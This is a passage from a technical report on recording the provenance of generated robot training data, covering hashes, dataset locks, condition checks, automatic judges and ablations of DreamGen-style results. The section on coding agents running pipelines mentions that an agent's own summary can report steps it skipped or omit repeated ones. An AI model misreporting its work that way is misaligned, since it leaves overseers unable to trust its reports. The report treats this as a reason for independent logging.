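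The words in brackets after each derivation are an addition to PROV, which allows extra labels on links. "Content" means the clip reuses something from its ancestor, such as its layout or motion. "Weights" means the ancestor is a model or influenced the result through a model's training. The developers can delete a clip that copies a faulty recording, but they can't remove that recording's influence from a generator without retraining the generator.

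### How much detail to keep

The trajectory is usually the best unit for a provenance record. Recording the history of each frame is rarely worthwhile, because a 20-second clip at 30 frames per second has 600 frames, nearly all with the same history. A record for each batch saves space but creates the problem of the 100,000 pairs. Facts that trajectories share, such as the generator's version, can be stored in one place that all their records point to. If something changes partway through a trajectory, its record can give a range, such as "frames 210 to 340: motion corrected by physics engine".

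Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues (2026), in *The Robot Data Factory*, also chose the single attempt as their unit. They describe a research facility in Abu Dhabi where robots repeat defined missions in a mock home, a marine environment and an energy site. Each attempt has an eight-part record: the instruction, the setup of the site, the robot, its observations, its actions, measurements from external instruments, metadata, and a score. Automatic checks look for missing streams, misaligned timestamps and lost tracking. Failed attempts stay in the dataset if the recording is sound, which helps with the shortage of recorded failures.

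A generated trajectory would fit this design only partly. The generator, prompt and seed would have to go under metadata, and the entry for external measurements would have to be marked to show that none were taken. Haddadin and colleagues have not yet tested whether data organised this way improves learning, so their work is evidence about how to build such a system, not about its benefits.

### Automatic capture and manual entry

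Ortega and colleagues identify five challenges. Two concern automation, because robot datasets are so large that software has to collect both the descriptions of files and the links between them. This is difficult because developers can't modify some components and have to wrap them in code that monitors their inputs and outputs. Default settings may not appear in any configuration file, and on a real robot some facts are available only at startup. The other three challenges are that existing vocabularies do not cover many kinds of robot data, robotics has few shared standards for describing it, and large datasets are hard to publish in a lasting, searchable form.

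The researchers still entered some things by hand, including authors, licences and descriptions of the maps. The same division seems sensible for generated data. Software should log everything it already has, such as seeds, versions, settings and times. People should supply what no program can determine, such as which café a photograph shows, and do so on the day they take the photograph.

A content hash, a short code computed from a file's bytes, is easy to generate automatically. Changing even one byte almost certainly changes the hash. Ortega and colleagues name each run after its place in the folder structure, which keeps names consistent when someone repeats a run. But a path stays the same when someone replaces the file, so the record also needs a hash.

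Compressing a video changes its hash, even if the picture looks identical, so the record should treat compression as an activity with its own input and output. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the hash was computed, but it is not evidence that the record describes the file correctly.

### Outside models with undisclosed training data

When the maker of a starting model publishes little about its data, developers can at least hash the weights, if they can download them, and save a dated copy of the maker's documentation. For a hosted model, where developers have no weights to hash, the best substitute is to record the full request, the time, any version name the service returned, and the output.

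The entry for training data should never be blank, because a blank could mean that there was none, that the maker would not disclose it, or that nobody asked. These need separate values. If a model's training data is marked "undisclosed", the record for anything made with that model has to inherit that value to be accurate, even though this is inconvenient.

*Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) took a similar approach to synthetic speech. Its audit preserved what was known about each item and showed where upstream information was missing. The paper separates how an item was generated from how it affected a model, and argues that without the generation history, attempts to trace a model's behaviour to its data become ambiguous.

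### When a generator, filter or mixture changes

Developers often improve their tools, so a record that was correct in April may be misleading by June. The simplest way to prevent this is never to edit an old entry. If the company fixes its generator, the fixed version becomes a new entity, generator-3.2, and trajectory-8812 still points to generator-3.1.

*RoboLineage* (2026) presents an open-source system that works this way. Robot teams collect attempts, train, test and collect more, and after a few rounds it is hard to tell why a particular attempt is in the dataset. The system stores every review, decision, dataset, checkpoint and evaluation as a small structured file with an identifier, a hash and a list of what it depends on. A correction is stored as a new file, with a reference to the old one and the reason for replacing it.

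In one case, the system accepted a cube-stacking attempt because the stack looked stable in the final camera view, but an object had slid out of place after the robot let go. The team later marked the attempt as an exception and linked it to an updated rule about waiting for objects to settle. Anyone examining a policy from before the correction can still see what its developers believed at the time.

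Before each training run, the system also writes a dataset lock, a fixed list of the selected attempts and their hashes. It then links the finished checkpoint to that lock, the starting policy and the code version. The researchers tested the system only on real attempts. It has no core node types for generators, prompts or generated videos, so a team using a data engine would have to add them.

The provenance record should document filters as carefully as generators. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026) compares three settings for its replay verification, a check on generated trajectories. On a sausage-slicing task, one type of policy succeeded 55% of the time at the 100% setting, 45% at 80%, and 20% at 50%. A record that described all three datasets only as "verified" would omit the setting, which mattered to these results. When developers change a threshold, they should rerun the filter and store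 the new decisions beside the old ones.

The mixture, or how often training draws on each kind of data, belongs in the training run's record because two policies can use the same dataset in different proportions. A percentage fixed in advance may not be enough. *WorldSample* (2026) describes a system that, while the policy is training, adapts its world model to new robot attempts and regulates how much synthetic data the policy uses. A dataset lock written before training can't list trajectories that don't exist yet. Developers of such a system have to save every version of the generator that produces data, label each trajectory with its generator version, and log which trajectories each training step drew.

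### What common formats can hold

Records often get lost when developers convert data for training. *RoboLineage* notes that an attempt may become a row in a table or part of a larger file and lose its connection to the earlier review. The new file therefore has to include the old identifier.

LeRobot, an open-source robot-learning library from Hugging Face, has a widely used dataset format. Version 3.0, released in 2025, stores actions and joint readings in tables, camera images in video files, and metadata such as the frame rate and robot type separately. The format suits recordings, but it has no standard place for a generator, prompt or seed, and it gives only one robot type for the whole dataset. Developers can add their own columns, so a practical solution is to store each trajectory's identifier in the dataset and keep the full provenance graph alongside it.

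Croissant, a format introduced by the industry group MLCommons in 2024, describes a dataset as a whole, including its files, their hashes, their fields and its licence. An extension also describes how people collected and processed the data. This helps people choose a dataset, but it does not by itself trace trajectory-8812 to clip-0417. Ortega and colleagues judge that Croissant and similar documentation schemes do not on their own provide formal provenance. Since Croissant also uses JSON-LD, developers can add PROV links to the same description.

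C2PA, a standard from a coalition of media and technology companies, attaches a signed history to an image or video. This history can record that a generative model made the file and list source pictures as ingredients. Of the three formats, C2PA comes closest to describing generation, but it is meant for media files, and a robot's wheel commands are usually stored in a separate table. Conversion is also a problem, because LeRobot's current format joins many attempts into one video file, and a re-encoded file no longer matches the original's signature. The signature shows who made the claim and whether the file has changed since, but the claim could still be false.

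### Three queries to test the record with

Developers can find out whether a record works by querying it before they need the answers. Three queries cover most emergencies.

**Find every descendant of a given real recording.** Suppose the company discovers that a camera was loose during clip-0417. In SPARQL, a query language for linked data, the search is one line:

```
SELECT ?item WHERE
  { ?item (prov:wasDerivedFrom|prov:hadMember)+ :clip-0417 }
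```

The plus sign means "follow these links for any number of steps". The search returns video-8812, trajectory-8812, dataset-lock-12 and policy-31. It also returns generator-3.1, which trained on the clip, and everything the generator has produced. The company can use the labels on the links to separate the clips that copy the faulty images from those affected only through the generator's weights.

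If a conversion script had dropped trajectory-8812's identifier, the search would stop there, and the company would wrongly conclude that the loose camera had affected no policy through this clip. If the record left out the members of the tuning set, the search would miss the path through the generator.

A provenance record that names the exact generator version lets developers find every trajectory from a faulty one. If generator-3.1 turns out to make puddles vanish partway through a clip, they can follow the links from that version to its videos, then to the datasets that include those videos and the policies trained on them. If the record listed only "generator 3" or the base model, they would have to either discard the output of every version or keep the faulty clips. With a hosted model, developers may have only a range of dates for identifying the affected clips.

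**Finding every ancestor that shows a given test site.** Before testing policy-31 in kitchen-C, the company wants to know whether any of the policy's training data came from there. The search collects all the policy's ancestors and selects those whose site is recorded as "kitchen-C". If someone photographed that kitchen and left the site blank, the search misses the photograph, so an empty result does not rule out training data from that kitchen.

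The query should therefore also return a list of ancestors whose site is unknown. This list will always include the base model's undisclosed training data. Each place also needs a single identifier, because if one engineer writes "kitchen-C" and another writes the restaurant's name, a search for one will miss the photographs labeled with the other.

### What the records cost

*RoboLineage* provides figures for the storage and work that such records require, both common objections to keeping them. Across 500 real attempts, the raw recordings averaged 72.6 MiB each and the structured records 68 KiB, or 0.09% as much. At that size, records for the 240,000 trajectories that DreamGen generated for one benchmark would fill about 17 GB, so storage is not a serious objection.

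The effect of provenance records on labour is harder to assess. Preparing a batch of 30 attempts for training took people an average of 130.2 minutes with the lab's usual methods and 54.3 minutes with the system. Most of the saving came from having AI models review the videos, which cut reviewing from 59.2 minutes to 9.4. The researchers did not measure the effect of the records separately, so the result shows that a process that includes them can be faster, but not that the records themselves save time. The figures also exclude the one-time work of connecting a new robot or training program.

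Reviewing becomes expensive at scale. Calls to outside models cost $11.60 per batch, or about 39 cents per attempt. At that rate, 240,000 trajectories would cost roughly $93,000. People reviewing at the lab's usual pace would need almost 7,900 hours, close to four years of full-time work. Logging a seed or a version takes almost no money or time once the code is in place.

There is some evidence that keeping a history improves the trained policy. In the same project, two versions of the system recommended which demonstrations to collect next. Both had the latest test results, but only one could use records from earlier rounds. After three rounds, the policy trained with the help of those records stacked cubes successfully in 83.3% of trials, compared with 70.0% for the other. For opening a drawer, the figures were 78.9% and 66.7%.

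Setup remains a burden. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that full compliance with the data-sharing principles they followed requires a substantial investment that small groups may be unable to make. Such a group could start with parent identifiers, hashes, exact model versions, seeds and a dataset lock, and add the formal vocabularies later. Those are enough to answer the first two queries, except where an outside model's history is undisclosed. Adding a site identifier to every photograph and recording makes the third query possible.

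### When a coding agent runs the pipeline

In the past, a developer could at least ask the colleague who had chosen the settings. But NVIDIA advertises that Cosmos Data Factory turns a prompt into a dataset "without human steering", so someone who requests nighttime footage may never see many of the settings that determine the result.

PROV can represent this arrangement because it allows a program to be an agent acting on behalf of a person. In the worked example, build-agent-4 ran the job for engineer-2. Choices that nobody consciously made are harder to record. For each important setting, the record should state whether a person asked for it, the coding agent picked it, or it was the default. If 10,000 clips have the same evening light because of a default, the developers should not describe that light as part of their test plan.

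The person's prompt is worth keeping, but it is a poor substitute for the commands that ran. NVIDIA's example setup prompt begins "Clone the CDF Orchestration repository", without giving a version. Given the same prompt a month later, the agent could download different code, so the record needs the exact version it downloaded.

The agent's summary of its work is also weak evidence, because a language model can report a step it skipped or leave out one it repeated. It is safer for the surrounding software to log each command, its settings and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The log should include failed and discarded attempts, so that the count of rejected clips covers every batch the agent tried.

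*RoboLineage* similarly uses AI agents to judge whether an attempt succeeded and whether it is useful for training, while fixed rules compute the hashes, check the format of each record and lock the dataset. The agents' judgements matched the experts' decisions on 482 of 500 attempts, but the agents admitted 4 of the 194 attempts that experts had rejected to the main training set. Format checks can't catch such errors because a wrong judgement can still be correctly formatted.

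People therefore still have to approve some decisions, and the record should show which ones. A single "responsible person" field would not distinguish "engineer-2 launched the job" from "engineer-2 looked at 50 of the clips."

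## Checking that a generated trajectory shows the condition its label names

In the worked record, the company asked for a wet floor in the evening, but nobody had yet checked whether the clip shows one. The requested condition is what developers ask the generator to depict, and the realised condition is what the output depicts. Training coverage depends on the realised condition because the policy learns from the images and actions.

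A prompt is weak evidence of what a video shows. Jang and colleagues gave four fine-tuned video models the same 47 starting frames, with instructions for behaviours absent from the models' robot training data. People judged that 74.5% of WAN2.1's videos showed the requested behaviour, compared with 14.9% of Hunyuan's. A developer who kept only the prompts could not tell the two sets of videos apart.

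Image models also sometimes fail to produce what developers request. *Grounded-Dreamer* used one to make realistic first frames for its videos and reports that the model succeeded about 65% of the time.

### Three checks

A developer has three things to check:

1. Does the video show the requested condition?
2. Does the motion obey physics?
3. Do the actions reproduce that motion on a robot or in a simulator?

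A video can pass one of these checks and fail another. In *RoboJudge*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people rate 800 generated videos of robots and human hands from 1 to 5. A video of a gripper that moves plausibly but never finishes packing the object scored 4 for physics and 2 for following the instruction. A video of a hand that completes the requested insertion, despite visible errors in the object and the contact, scored 3 for physics and 5 for following the instruction.

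Replaying the actions in a simulator can expose errors that are not visible in the video. From a single camera, a gripper in front of a cup can look the same as a gripper touching it. *Grounded-Dreamer* includes a video in which a robot appears to succeed at its task, but when the researchers replayed the inferred actions in a simulator, the gripper was in the wrong place and the attempt failed.

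The redrawn wet-floor clip could pass all three checks if the developers were careless, even though its wheel commands come from a dry floor. A useful check would test whether those commands would produce the same motion on a wet floor, and developers cannot test this in a simulator set to the friction of dry tiles.

### DreamGen Bench

Jang and colleagues built DreamGen Bench to compare video models as sources of robot data. Its GR1 humanoid set has 50 starting frames for new objects, 47 for new behaviours and 30 for new environments. Another 48 frames come from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. The researchers tested four models before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for GR1 used only 100 recordings.

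Two vision-language models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, acted as automatic judges and gave each video a pass or a fail for following its instruction. People did the same for the fine-tuned models. The pass rates for new behaviours were:

| Fine-tuned model | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan | 38.3% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| CogVideoX | 44.0% | 28.0% | 21.3% |
| WAN2.1 | 72.3% | 55.3% | 74.5% |
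| Cosmos | 59.6% | 61.7% | 68.1% |

GPT-4o passed about twice as many CogVideoX videos as people did, but its pass rate for WAN2.1 was within about two points of theirs. The paper is slightly inconsistent about the human score for WAN2.1, which one appendix table gives as 70.2%.

The human scores for new environments conflict more seriously. The main results give 43.2% for Hunyuan, 61.1% for CogVideoX, 67.4% for WAN2.1 and 53.3% for Cosmos, while the appendix gives 20.0%, 30.0%, 43.3% and 53.3%, in the same order. The appendix figures correspond to 6, 9, 13 and 16 videos out of 30. No whole number out of 30 gives 61.1% or 67.4%, so the appendix is more likely to be right if each video received a single pass or fail. The top-ranked model also changes, from WAN2.1 in the main results to Cosmos in the appendix.

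The paper describes its physics scores as the average of physics ratings from two automatic judges. But all 16 physics scores for the fine-tuned models equal, to within rounding, the average of two instruction-following scores, one from Qwen2.5-VL and one from people. The cause may be a mislabelled column or a calculation error. Either way, these scores are not good evidence that the motion obeys physics.

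### A high correlation can hide a wrong level

Jang and colleagues support their automatic scores by comparing them with human scores. For new behaviours, GPT-4o's scores have a correlation of 0.96 with human scores across the four models. However, GPT-4o overstated the pass rate for CogVideoX by 23 percentage points.

This is possible because correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If $X$ is the judge's score and $Y$ is people's, then for any constant $a$ and any positive $b$:

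$$r(a + bX,\ Y) = r(X,\ Y)$$

A judge could therefore add 20 points to every model's score without changing the correlation. GPT-4o scored the models from 38% to 72%, while people scored them from 15% to 75%. Both put the same two models at the bottom, but GPT-4o rated those two far too highly.

RoboCasa is a more extreme case. Qwen2.5-VL passed between 8% and 29% of each fine-tuned model's videos, while people passed between 79% and 94%, yet the two sets of pass rates had a correlation of 0.92. A developer who used that judge as a filter would have discarded most of the good clips. The correlation is also based on only four models, which is very few. For new environments, the appendix reports a correlation of 1.00 for GPT-4o, but its figures give about 0.85.

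Correlation between the judge's scores and people's is a reasonable measure for choosing between video models, which mainly requires ranking them, but counting training coverage requires the scores themselves to be accurate. Ma and colleagues therefore also report the average squared difference between the two sets of scores, which increases when a judge is consistently too generous or too strict.

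Newer judges still have trouble with physics. Ma and colleagues tested 29 of them and found that GPT-5.5's physics scores had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's. In one video, it missed duplicated stickers and extra hands. Another judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, reported that a robot had put a bottle on its target when the bottle had landed beside it. The researchers also trained their own judge, whose physics scores had a correlation of 0.645 with people's and so account for about 42% of the variation in people's ratings. *RoboWorM* (2026) also finds that vision-language models struggle to judge robot physics and whether several camera views agree.

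### How many of 1,000 clips count?

Suppose a developer asks the fine-tuned CogVideoX model for 1,000 clips of new behaviours and labels each clip with its prompt. If the clips resemble those in the benchmark, the number that count as coverage depends heavily on the judge:

| How the developer counts | CogVideoX | WAN2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| By prompt | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| GPT-4o | 440 | 723 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 280 | 553 |
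| People | 213 | 745 |

Filtering with GPT-4o would leave 440 CogVideoX clips. Even if these included all 213 correctly labelled ones, the other 227, more than half, would be mislabelled. The figure of 213 is uncertain because people passed only 10 of the 47 test videos. Its standard 95% interval runs from about 120 to 350.

For WAN2.1, GPT-4o passed 34 of the 47 test videos and people passed 35. Despite these similar totals, they could have disagreed on as many as 25 videos. A developer has to compare the labels video by video to find out whether GPT-4o and people passed the same ones.

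More recent models score higher on DreamGen Bench. *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) reports scores of 83% to 89% for the three leading models on new behaviours, with Qwen2.5-VL as the judge. But one automatic judge is not enough to establish that these scores are accurate. In *GigaWorld-0*, Ye and colleagues tested the video model Wan2.2-5B with two judges on the same task. The Qwen judge passed 83.0% of the model's videos, while the GPT judge passed 28.0%. The paper gives no human scores to show which judge was more accurate.

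No fixed correction would solve this, because Qwen was the stricter judge for three of the four models in the earlier results and the more lenient one here. Ye and colleagues also noticed that the prompts in DreamGen Bench's released code differ from those in the paper. Developers should therefore record the judge's version and prompt with its verdict.

### What filters miss

Developers usually run automatic filters before training. GigaWorld-0's composite quality score combines geometry, agreement between camera views, match with the text, and physical plausibility. Ye and colleagues do not give the weights or the threshold. If the score were a plain average, a clip that scored 0.40 for matching the text and 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90 on the other measures would still score 0.80. A clip labeled "wet floor" that shows realistic dry tiles could therefore pass. Setting a separate minimum for each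 measure would prevent this.

Combining several measures also helps less when they share a source. Ye and colleagues cite the same NVIDIA model, Cosmos-Reason1, for both text match and plausibility. NVIDIA also promotes its Cosmos Reason model for writing a generator's prompts and for selecting the best output. If the model confuses polished tiles with wet ones, it could make that mistake in both jobs.

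A filter that measures only image quality, like the one in the worked record, is a weak test of physics. Ma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.078 between one such measure, MUSIQ, and people's physics ratings.

NVIDIA's *Attribute Verification Checker Container* tests whether an altered video shows the attributes the developer requested, so developers can discard videos that do not. NVIDIA's *Hallucination Checker Container* compares the original and altered videos to find moving objects that the generator added, removed or changed. It would probably miss a puddle that vanishes halfway through the video, since a puddle is not a moving object.

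*Grounded-Dreamer* reconstructs the scene in a simulator, replays the inferred actions there, and keeps only the trajectories that complete the task. The effect on sausage slicing was typical of the seven real-world tasks. Across all seven, the same type of policy averaged 42.9% success when every training trajectory had passed replay and 21.4% when half had failed.

But replay tests whether the task succeeds, and many conditions do not affect success in the simulator. The researchers used an image model to change the lighting and tablecloth in the first frames. If the generator had turned evening light back into daylight, the replayed arm would still have picked up the object. Policies trained on the generated data succeeded in 36.4% of trials in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 7.1% for policies trained on real recordings. This suggests that the changes gave the policies some useful variety,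 but it does not show which lighting the clips contained.

*RoboProbe* (2026) points out that a replay may fail because the model that inferred the actions made an error, particularly when the motion is unfamiliar or the generated robot is deformed. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) checks individual steps as well as the final result, which at least shows where an attempt went wrong. Replay also depends on having a suitable simulator, and Jang and colleagues consider current simulation methods inadequate for tasks such as folding towels and wiping up liquids. Replay is therefore least reliable for some of the tasks for which developers most want generated data.

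### Robots with the wrong shape

A generator can also draw the robot incorrectly. *RoboDream* describes "embodiment hallucinations", in which the robot's shape or joint movement differs from the real machine's. For example, a forearm might grow longer during a reach, so the video shows the gripper arriving at a cup the real arm could not reach. A policy trained on the resulting actions may fail on the physical robot.

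RoboDream starts with a valid robot motion, renders the arm in a simulator, and has the generator draw the scene around it. This keeps the arm's shape and path close to the real ones, but the generator can still invent the contact with the object. In one version, an operator moves the robot through empty air and the generator adds the objects afterwards, so a clip labelled "picks up the marker" comes from a robot that picked up nothing. The researchers used one set of 50 such motions for three pick-and-place tasks. Policies trained this way did nearly as well as those trained on ordinary recordings, with average success of 32.5% against 36.3%.

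A stable-looking robot does not guarantee a good trajectory either. *Dream.exe* (2026) scored videos by appearance and then extracted the robot's path from them. CosmosPolicy-BenchCam, a model trained on robot footage, scored highest for keeping the robot stable, but general video models such as Wan 2.7 and Kling 3.0 matched or beat it on several measures of the gripper's path.

### How filtering can narrow coverage

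Even a perfect filter changes the mix of conditions, because generators fail more often on some than on others. If developers request $n_c$ clips of condition $c$ and a fraction $p_c$ pass, that condition's share of the filtered dataset is:

$$\text{share}_c = \frac{n_c\,p_c}{\sum_k n_k\,p_k}$$

In DreamGen Bench, people passed 72.0% of CogVideoX's videos of new objects but 21.3% of its videos of new behaviours. Given 1,000 clips of each kind, a filter that made the same decisions as people would keep about 720 clips of new objects and 213 of new behaviours. New behaviours would fall from half of the dataset to 23%, even though every decision was correct.

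An imperfect filter can do more damage by favoring clips in which the difficult condition never appeared. Suppose the restaurant robot's developers request 1,000 wet-floor clips, and the generator draws water in 600 but leaves the tiles dry in 400. Flickering reflections look like errors, so the filter passes only 10% of the clips with water and 90% of those without. It keeps 60 clips with water and 360 without.

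Filtering left the developers with 420 clips labelled "wet floor", but reduced the proportion that show water from 60% to 14%. They may not suspect a problem from the acceptance rate of 42%. If they had also requested 1,000 dry-floor clips and kept 900, almost a third of the dataset would be labelled "wet floor", but under 5% would show one.

Filters that keep only successful attempts remove slips and near misses, which are already scarce in real recordings. Developers may want to store these clips separately, with labels that describe what went wrong.

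### A procedure for checking conditions

The following steps let developers estimate how much of each condition their data contains:

1. Define each condition in terms that a person can see. "Wet" might mean that water covers part of the robot's path for at least half of the clip.
2. Draw a random sample for each condition before filtering. If there are too many combinations, sample each value of each factor, then add the combinations that matter most for safety.
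3. Have two people label each clip without seeing its prompt, and have a third settle disagreements. The question should be neutral, such as "Is the floor wet, dry or impossible to tell?" DreamGen Bench's prompt for Qwen2.5-VL instead begins "The video shows a robot arm completing a specific task", which presupposes success.
4. Run the automatic judge on the same clips and calculate its error separately for each condition.
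5. Count the clips requested, generated, rejected and kept in each condition, so that any narrowing is visible.
6. Store the requested and realised conditions in separate fields, and calculate training coverage from the realised one.

Labelling takes practice. Ma and colleagues trained 20 graduate-level annotators over four rounds of 100 videos each, and their agreement improved as they went.

For the fourth step, developers should label some clips that the judge passed and some that it rejected. Suppose the judge passes 600 of 1,000 wet-floor clips. People look at 100 of the passed clips and find that 70 show a wet floor, then look at 100 of the rejected ones and find 10. The estimated number of wet-floor clips is:

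$$600 \times \frac{70}{100} + 400 \times \frac{10}{100} = 460$$

If the developers keep only the clips that passed, they should expect about 420 to be wet and about 180 to have the wrong label. Sampling error alone means the number of wet clips could be between roughly 360 and 470. They should repeat the estimate whenever the generator or the judge changes.

People can see whether tiles shine, but they cannot tell from a video how slippery the floor was when the robot moved. The realised condition therefore needs separate values for the images and the motion. After checking the clip from the worked record, the company could add this entry:

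```
entity check-8812
  derived_from: trajectory-8812
  requested_condition: wet floor, evening
  realised_images: wet floor, evening
  realised_motion: dry floor, from clip-0417
  labelled_by: person-7, person-9      saw_prompt: no
  automatic_judge: judge-2.1           judge_prompt: prompt-J4
  automatic_result: pass
```

This clip counts towards coverage of what a wet floor looks like, but adds nothing to coverage of how to drive on one.

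## Measuring which data shaped the policy

Presence, exposure and influence need separate measurements. Presence means that a clip is in the dataset, exposure is how often training used it, and influence is how much the clip changed the policy's behaviour. A clip can be in the dataset but rarely used in training, and even one used thousands of times can have no effect on what the robot does.

### Files and draws

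For most of the humanoid tasks in DreamGen, Jang and colleagues trained policies on 10 real trajectories and 300 generated ones, sampling the two kinds 1:1. Generated trajectories therefore made up 97% of the dataset but only 50% of the examples sampled during training.

If training makes $N$ draws and takes a share $q_s$ of them from a source with $n_s$ trajectories, the average exposure of each trajectory from that source is:

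$$e_s = \frac{N\,q_s}{n_s}$$

Over 60,000 draws, each real trajectory would be drawn 3,000 times and each generated one 100 times, a ratio of 30 to 1. This assumes all trajectories are equally long. A draw is usually a short stretch of a trajectory, so longer trajectories tend to be drawn more often.

"97% generated" and "half real" both describe this training run correctly, so a reader needs both figures. The trajectory counts also have to be right. Folding used 25 real trajectories, which lowers the ratio of generated to real trajectories to 12. For picking up strawberries with the SO-100 arm, the ratio is either 4 or 3, because there were 10 real trajectories and the paper gives 40 generated ones in its main text but 30 in its appendix.

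Exposure can also differ between the images and the movements in a trajectory. If 90% of the draws come from real recordings with redrawn images, a generator made 90% of the images, but a real robot performed all of the movements.

### Removing one source at a time

To measure how a set of training data influenced a policy, developers have to know how the policy would have behaved without that data. The most direct way to find out is to train a second policy without it, keeping the starting weights, code and settings the same, and test both policies in the same conditions.

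Developers who remove a data source to measure its effect must decide whether to keep the number of training steps the same. If they do, dropping the generated half of DreamGen's mixture means the policy trains on each real trajectory twice as often. The comparison then combines the effect of removing generated data with the effect of training more on real data. Shortening the training avoids this, but the resulting policy has trained less. Developers should report which option they chose and repeat each run with several seeds, because two runs on identical data can produce different policies.

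Jang and colleagues ran a version of this experiment in RoboCasa, the simulated kitchen, with 24 tasks and the policy GR00T N1:

| Training data | Average success |
|---|---|
| 7,200 of the benchmark's own trajectories | 49.6% |
| 240,000 generated trajectories | 20.6% |
| Both | 57.6% |

Removing the generated data from the full mixture lowers the score by 8 percentage points, and removing the benchmark's own data lowers it by 37. These drops do not add up to the full mixture's score of 57.6 because the policy can learn some of the same things from either source. Generated data added about 20 points when the policy had no other training data, but only 8 when it already had good demonstrations, so no single number describes its contribution.

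Most of the average improvement came from the eight pick-and-place tasks, where average success rose from 22.5% to 39.9% when the team added generated data. On the other sixteen tasks, it rose only from 63.1% to 66.5%, and success fell on seven of them.

A source removed from the policy's dataset still influences the policy through the video model. In RoboCasa, the video model trained on 1,200 human demonstrations, and for the real humanoid it trained on the same few recordings of each task as the policy. To remove those recordings completely, the team would have had to retrain the video model and regenerate all 300 clips.

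### DreamGen's results by task and policy

On physical robots, Jang and colleagues compared policies trained on a few real trajectories with policies trained on the same trajectories plus generated ones. Diffusion Policy, one of the three they tested, turns random noise into a sequence of actions over several steps. The other two, π0 and GR00T N1, are vision-language-action models. Each cell below gives the score without generated data, then with it:

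| Task | Diffusion Policy | π0 | GR00T N1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1: hammering | 35% → 15% | not tested | 60% → 65% |
| GR1: wiping | 23.3% → 33.3% | not tested | 36.6% → 49% |
| GR1: folding | 6.6% → 26.4% | not tested | 27% → 37% |
| GR1: stacking bowls | 25% → 35% | not tested | 25% → 35% |
| Franka: pick and place | 20% → 30% | 30% → 40% | 40% → 60% |
| Franka: stacking cubes | 0% → 20% | 10% → 20% | 10% → 20% |
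| Franka: using a tool | 10% → 10% | 20% → 20% | 20% → 30% |
| SO-100: strawberries | not tested | not tested | 17% → 26% |
| SO-100: noughts and crosses | not tested | not tested | 25% → 65% |

The paper says that generated trajectories consistently improved performance. That is a fair description of GR00T N1, which improved on all nine tasks, but not of Diffusion Policy. Diffusion Policy's average over the four humanoid tasks rose from 22% to 27%, but its hammering score fell from 35% to 15%, a drop that the average alone does not show.

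GR00T N1 scored slightly higher with the hammering clips, so the clips cannot simply have been bad. Jang and colleagues tentatively attribute GR00T N1's larger gains to its separate handling of real and generated actions, which Diffusion Policy lacks. Errors in the pseudo-actions could also have contributed, since the inverse dynamics model had not been trained on hammering. Retraining that model on the hammering recordings and relabelling the same clips would test this explanation.

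More real data helped the humanoid much more than generated data did. With all 100 recordings of each task and no generated data, GR00T N1 averaged 69%, compared with 37% on the small set and 46% on the small set plus generated trajectories. For the SO-100 playing noughts and crosses, generated data helped more than additional real data. The policy scored 65% when trained on 13 real trajectories plus generated ones, and 40% when trained on the full set of 50 real trajectories.

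### What ten trials can show

Each of these scores comes from ten trials, and many include partial credit. In hammering, the robot earned half a point for picking up the hammer and a full point for hitting the nail. A score of 35% is 3.5 points, which could mean three hits and one pickup, or seven pickups and no hits, so the percentages do not show how often Diffusion Policy hit the nail, with or without the generated clips.

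Chance also has a large effect on ten trials. For scores between 0 and 1 with true averages $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference after $n$ trials each is at most:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With ten trials of each policy, the standard error of the difference between 35% and 15% is about 19 points, so the 20-point fall in hammering could easily be luck. The average over four tasks is steadier, but its standard error is still up to 9 points, so the 5-point rise is not established either. Reliably detecting a fall from 35% to 15% would have required roughly 70 trials of each policy.

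The results are more convincing together than individually. Of the 19 comparisons in the table, 16 show a rise, two show no change and one shows a fall. This split would be surprising if generated data had no effect, although the comparisons are not independent, because different policies trained on the same clips. Ten trials per task can therefore support a general conclusion that the data helped, but usually not a conclusion about one task. They also do not measure how much the result would vary if the developers retrained the policy.

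### Varying the share of generated data

Comparing several proportions gives more information than comparing none with some. For GigaBrain-0, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on 50 real trajectories and raised the share of draws from generated data in stages from 0 to 90%. They ran three such tests:

- **Appearance.** The real recordings showed only white garments, and the generated data changed their colours and textures. The robot then folded ten garments, five times each. Success reached nearly 70% when half the draws were generated, and more than 80% at shares of 75% and 90%.
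- **Placement.** The real recordings of clearing a table showed one arrangement of bowls. The generated data put realistic images over simulated attempts with other arrangements. Across 50 trials in ten layouts, success passed 90% when 75% of the draws were generated.
- **Viewpoint.** The real recordings came from one camera position, and the generated data showed the scene from others. Across 45 trials from nine viewpoints, success exceeded 80% at a share of 90%.

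These results are good evidence that the generated data helped with new conditions, partly because success rose with the share of generated data. But most of the trials were in new conditions, and only five of the 50 folding trials used the white garment. If success on that garment had fallen from five out of five to three out of five, total success would have dropped by just 4 points, and improvements on the other garments could have hidden the drop.

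Raising the share of generated data also reduced training on real data, because each run had a fixed 2.56 million draws (20,000 steps of 128). Each of the 50 real trajectories received about 51,000 draws without generated data, but only about 5,100 when the generated share was 90%. The best mixture might therefore change if the team trained for longer.

In the placement test, the simulator supplied the new arrangements and the movements, while the generator supplied the realistic appearance. Ye and colleagues credit both. The experiment did not include a policy trained on the simulator's original images, so it does not show how much the generator added.

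### Replacing half of the real data

Developers may also want to know whether they can collect fewer recordings and generate the rest. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DexTouch-WM* with a world model that predicts both camera images and the pressure on a robot's hand. They trained some policies on 200 real trajectories per task and others on 100 real and 100 generated ones.

Each generated trajectory kept the starting observation and the recorded actions of a real trajectory that the world model had not trained on. The model predicted only what the robot would see and feel afterwards. Any loss of performance therefore comes from the predicted observations, not wrong action labels.

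The researchers made two versions of the world model. They adapted one to the tasks using robot recordings alone, and the other using half robot and half human recordings. These are the average scores over four tasks, with ten trials per task and partial credit on three of them:

| Policy | All real | Half generated, robot-trained model | Half generated, robot-and-human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-1 | 0.731 | 0.688 | 0.694 |
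| π0.5 | 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.494 |
| X-VLA | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.400 |

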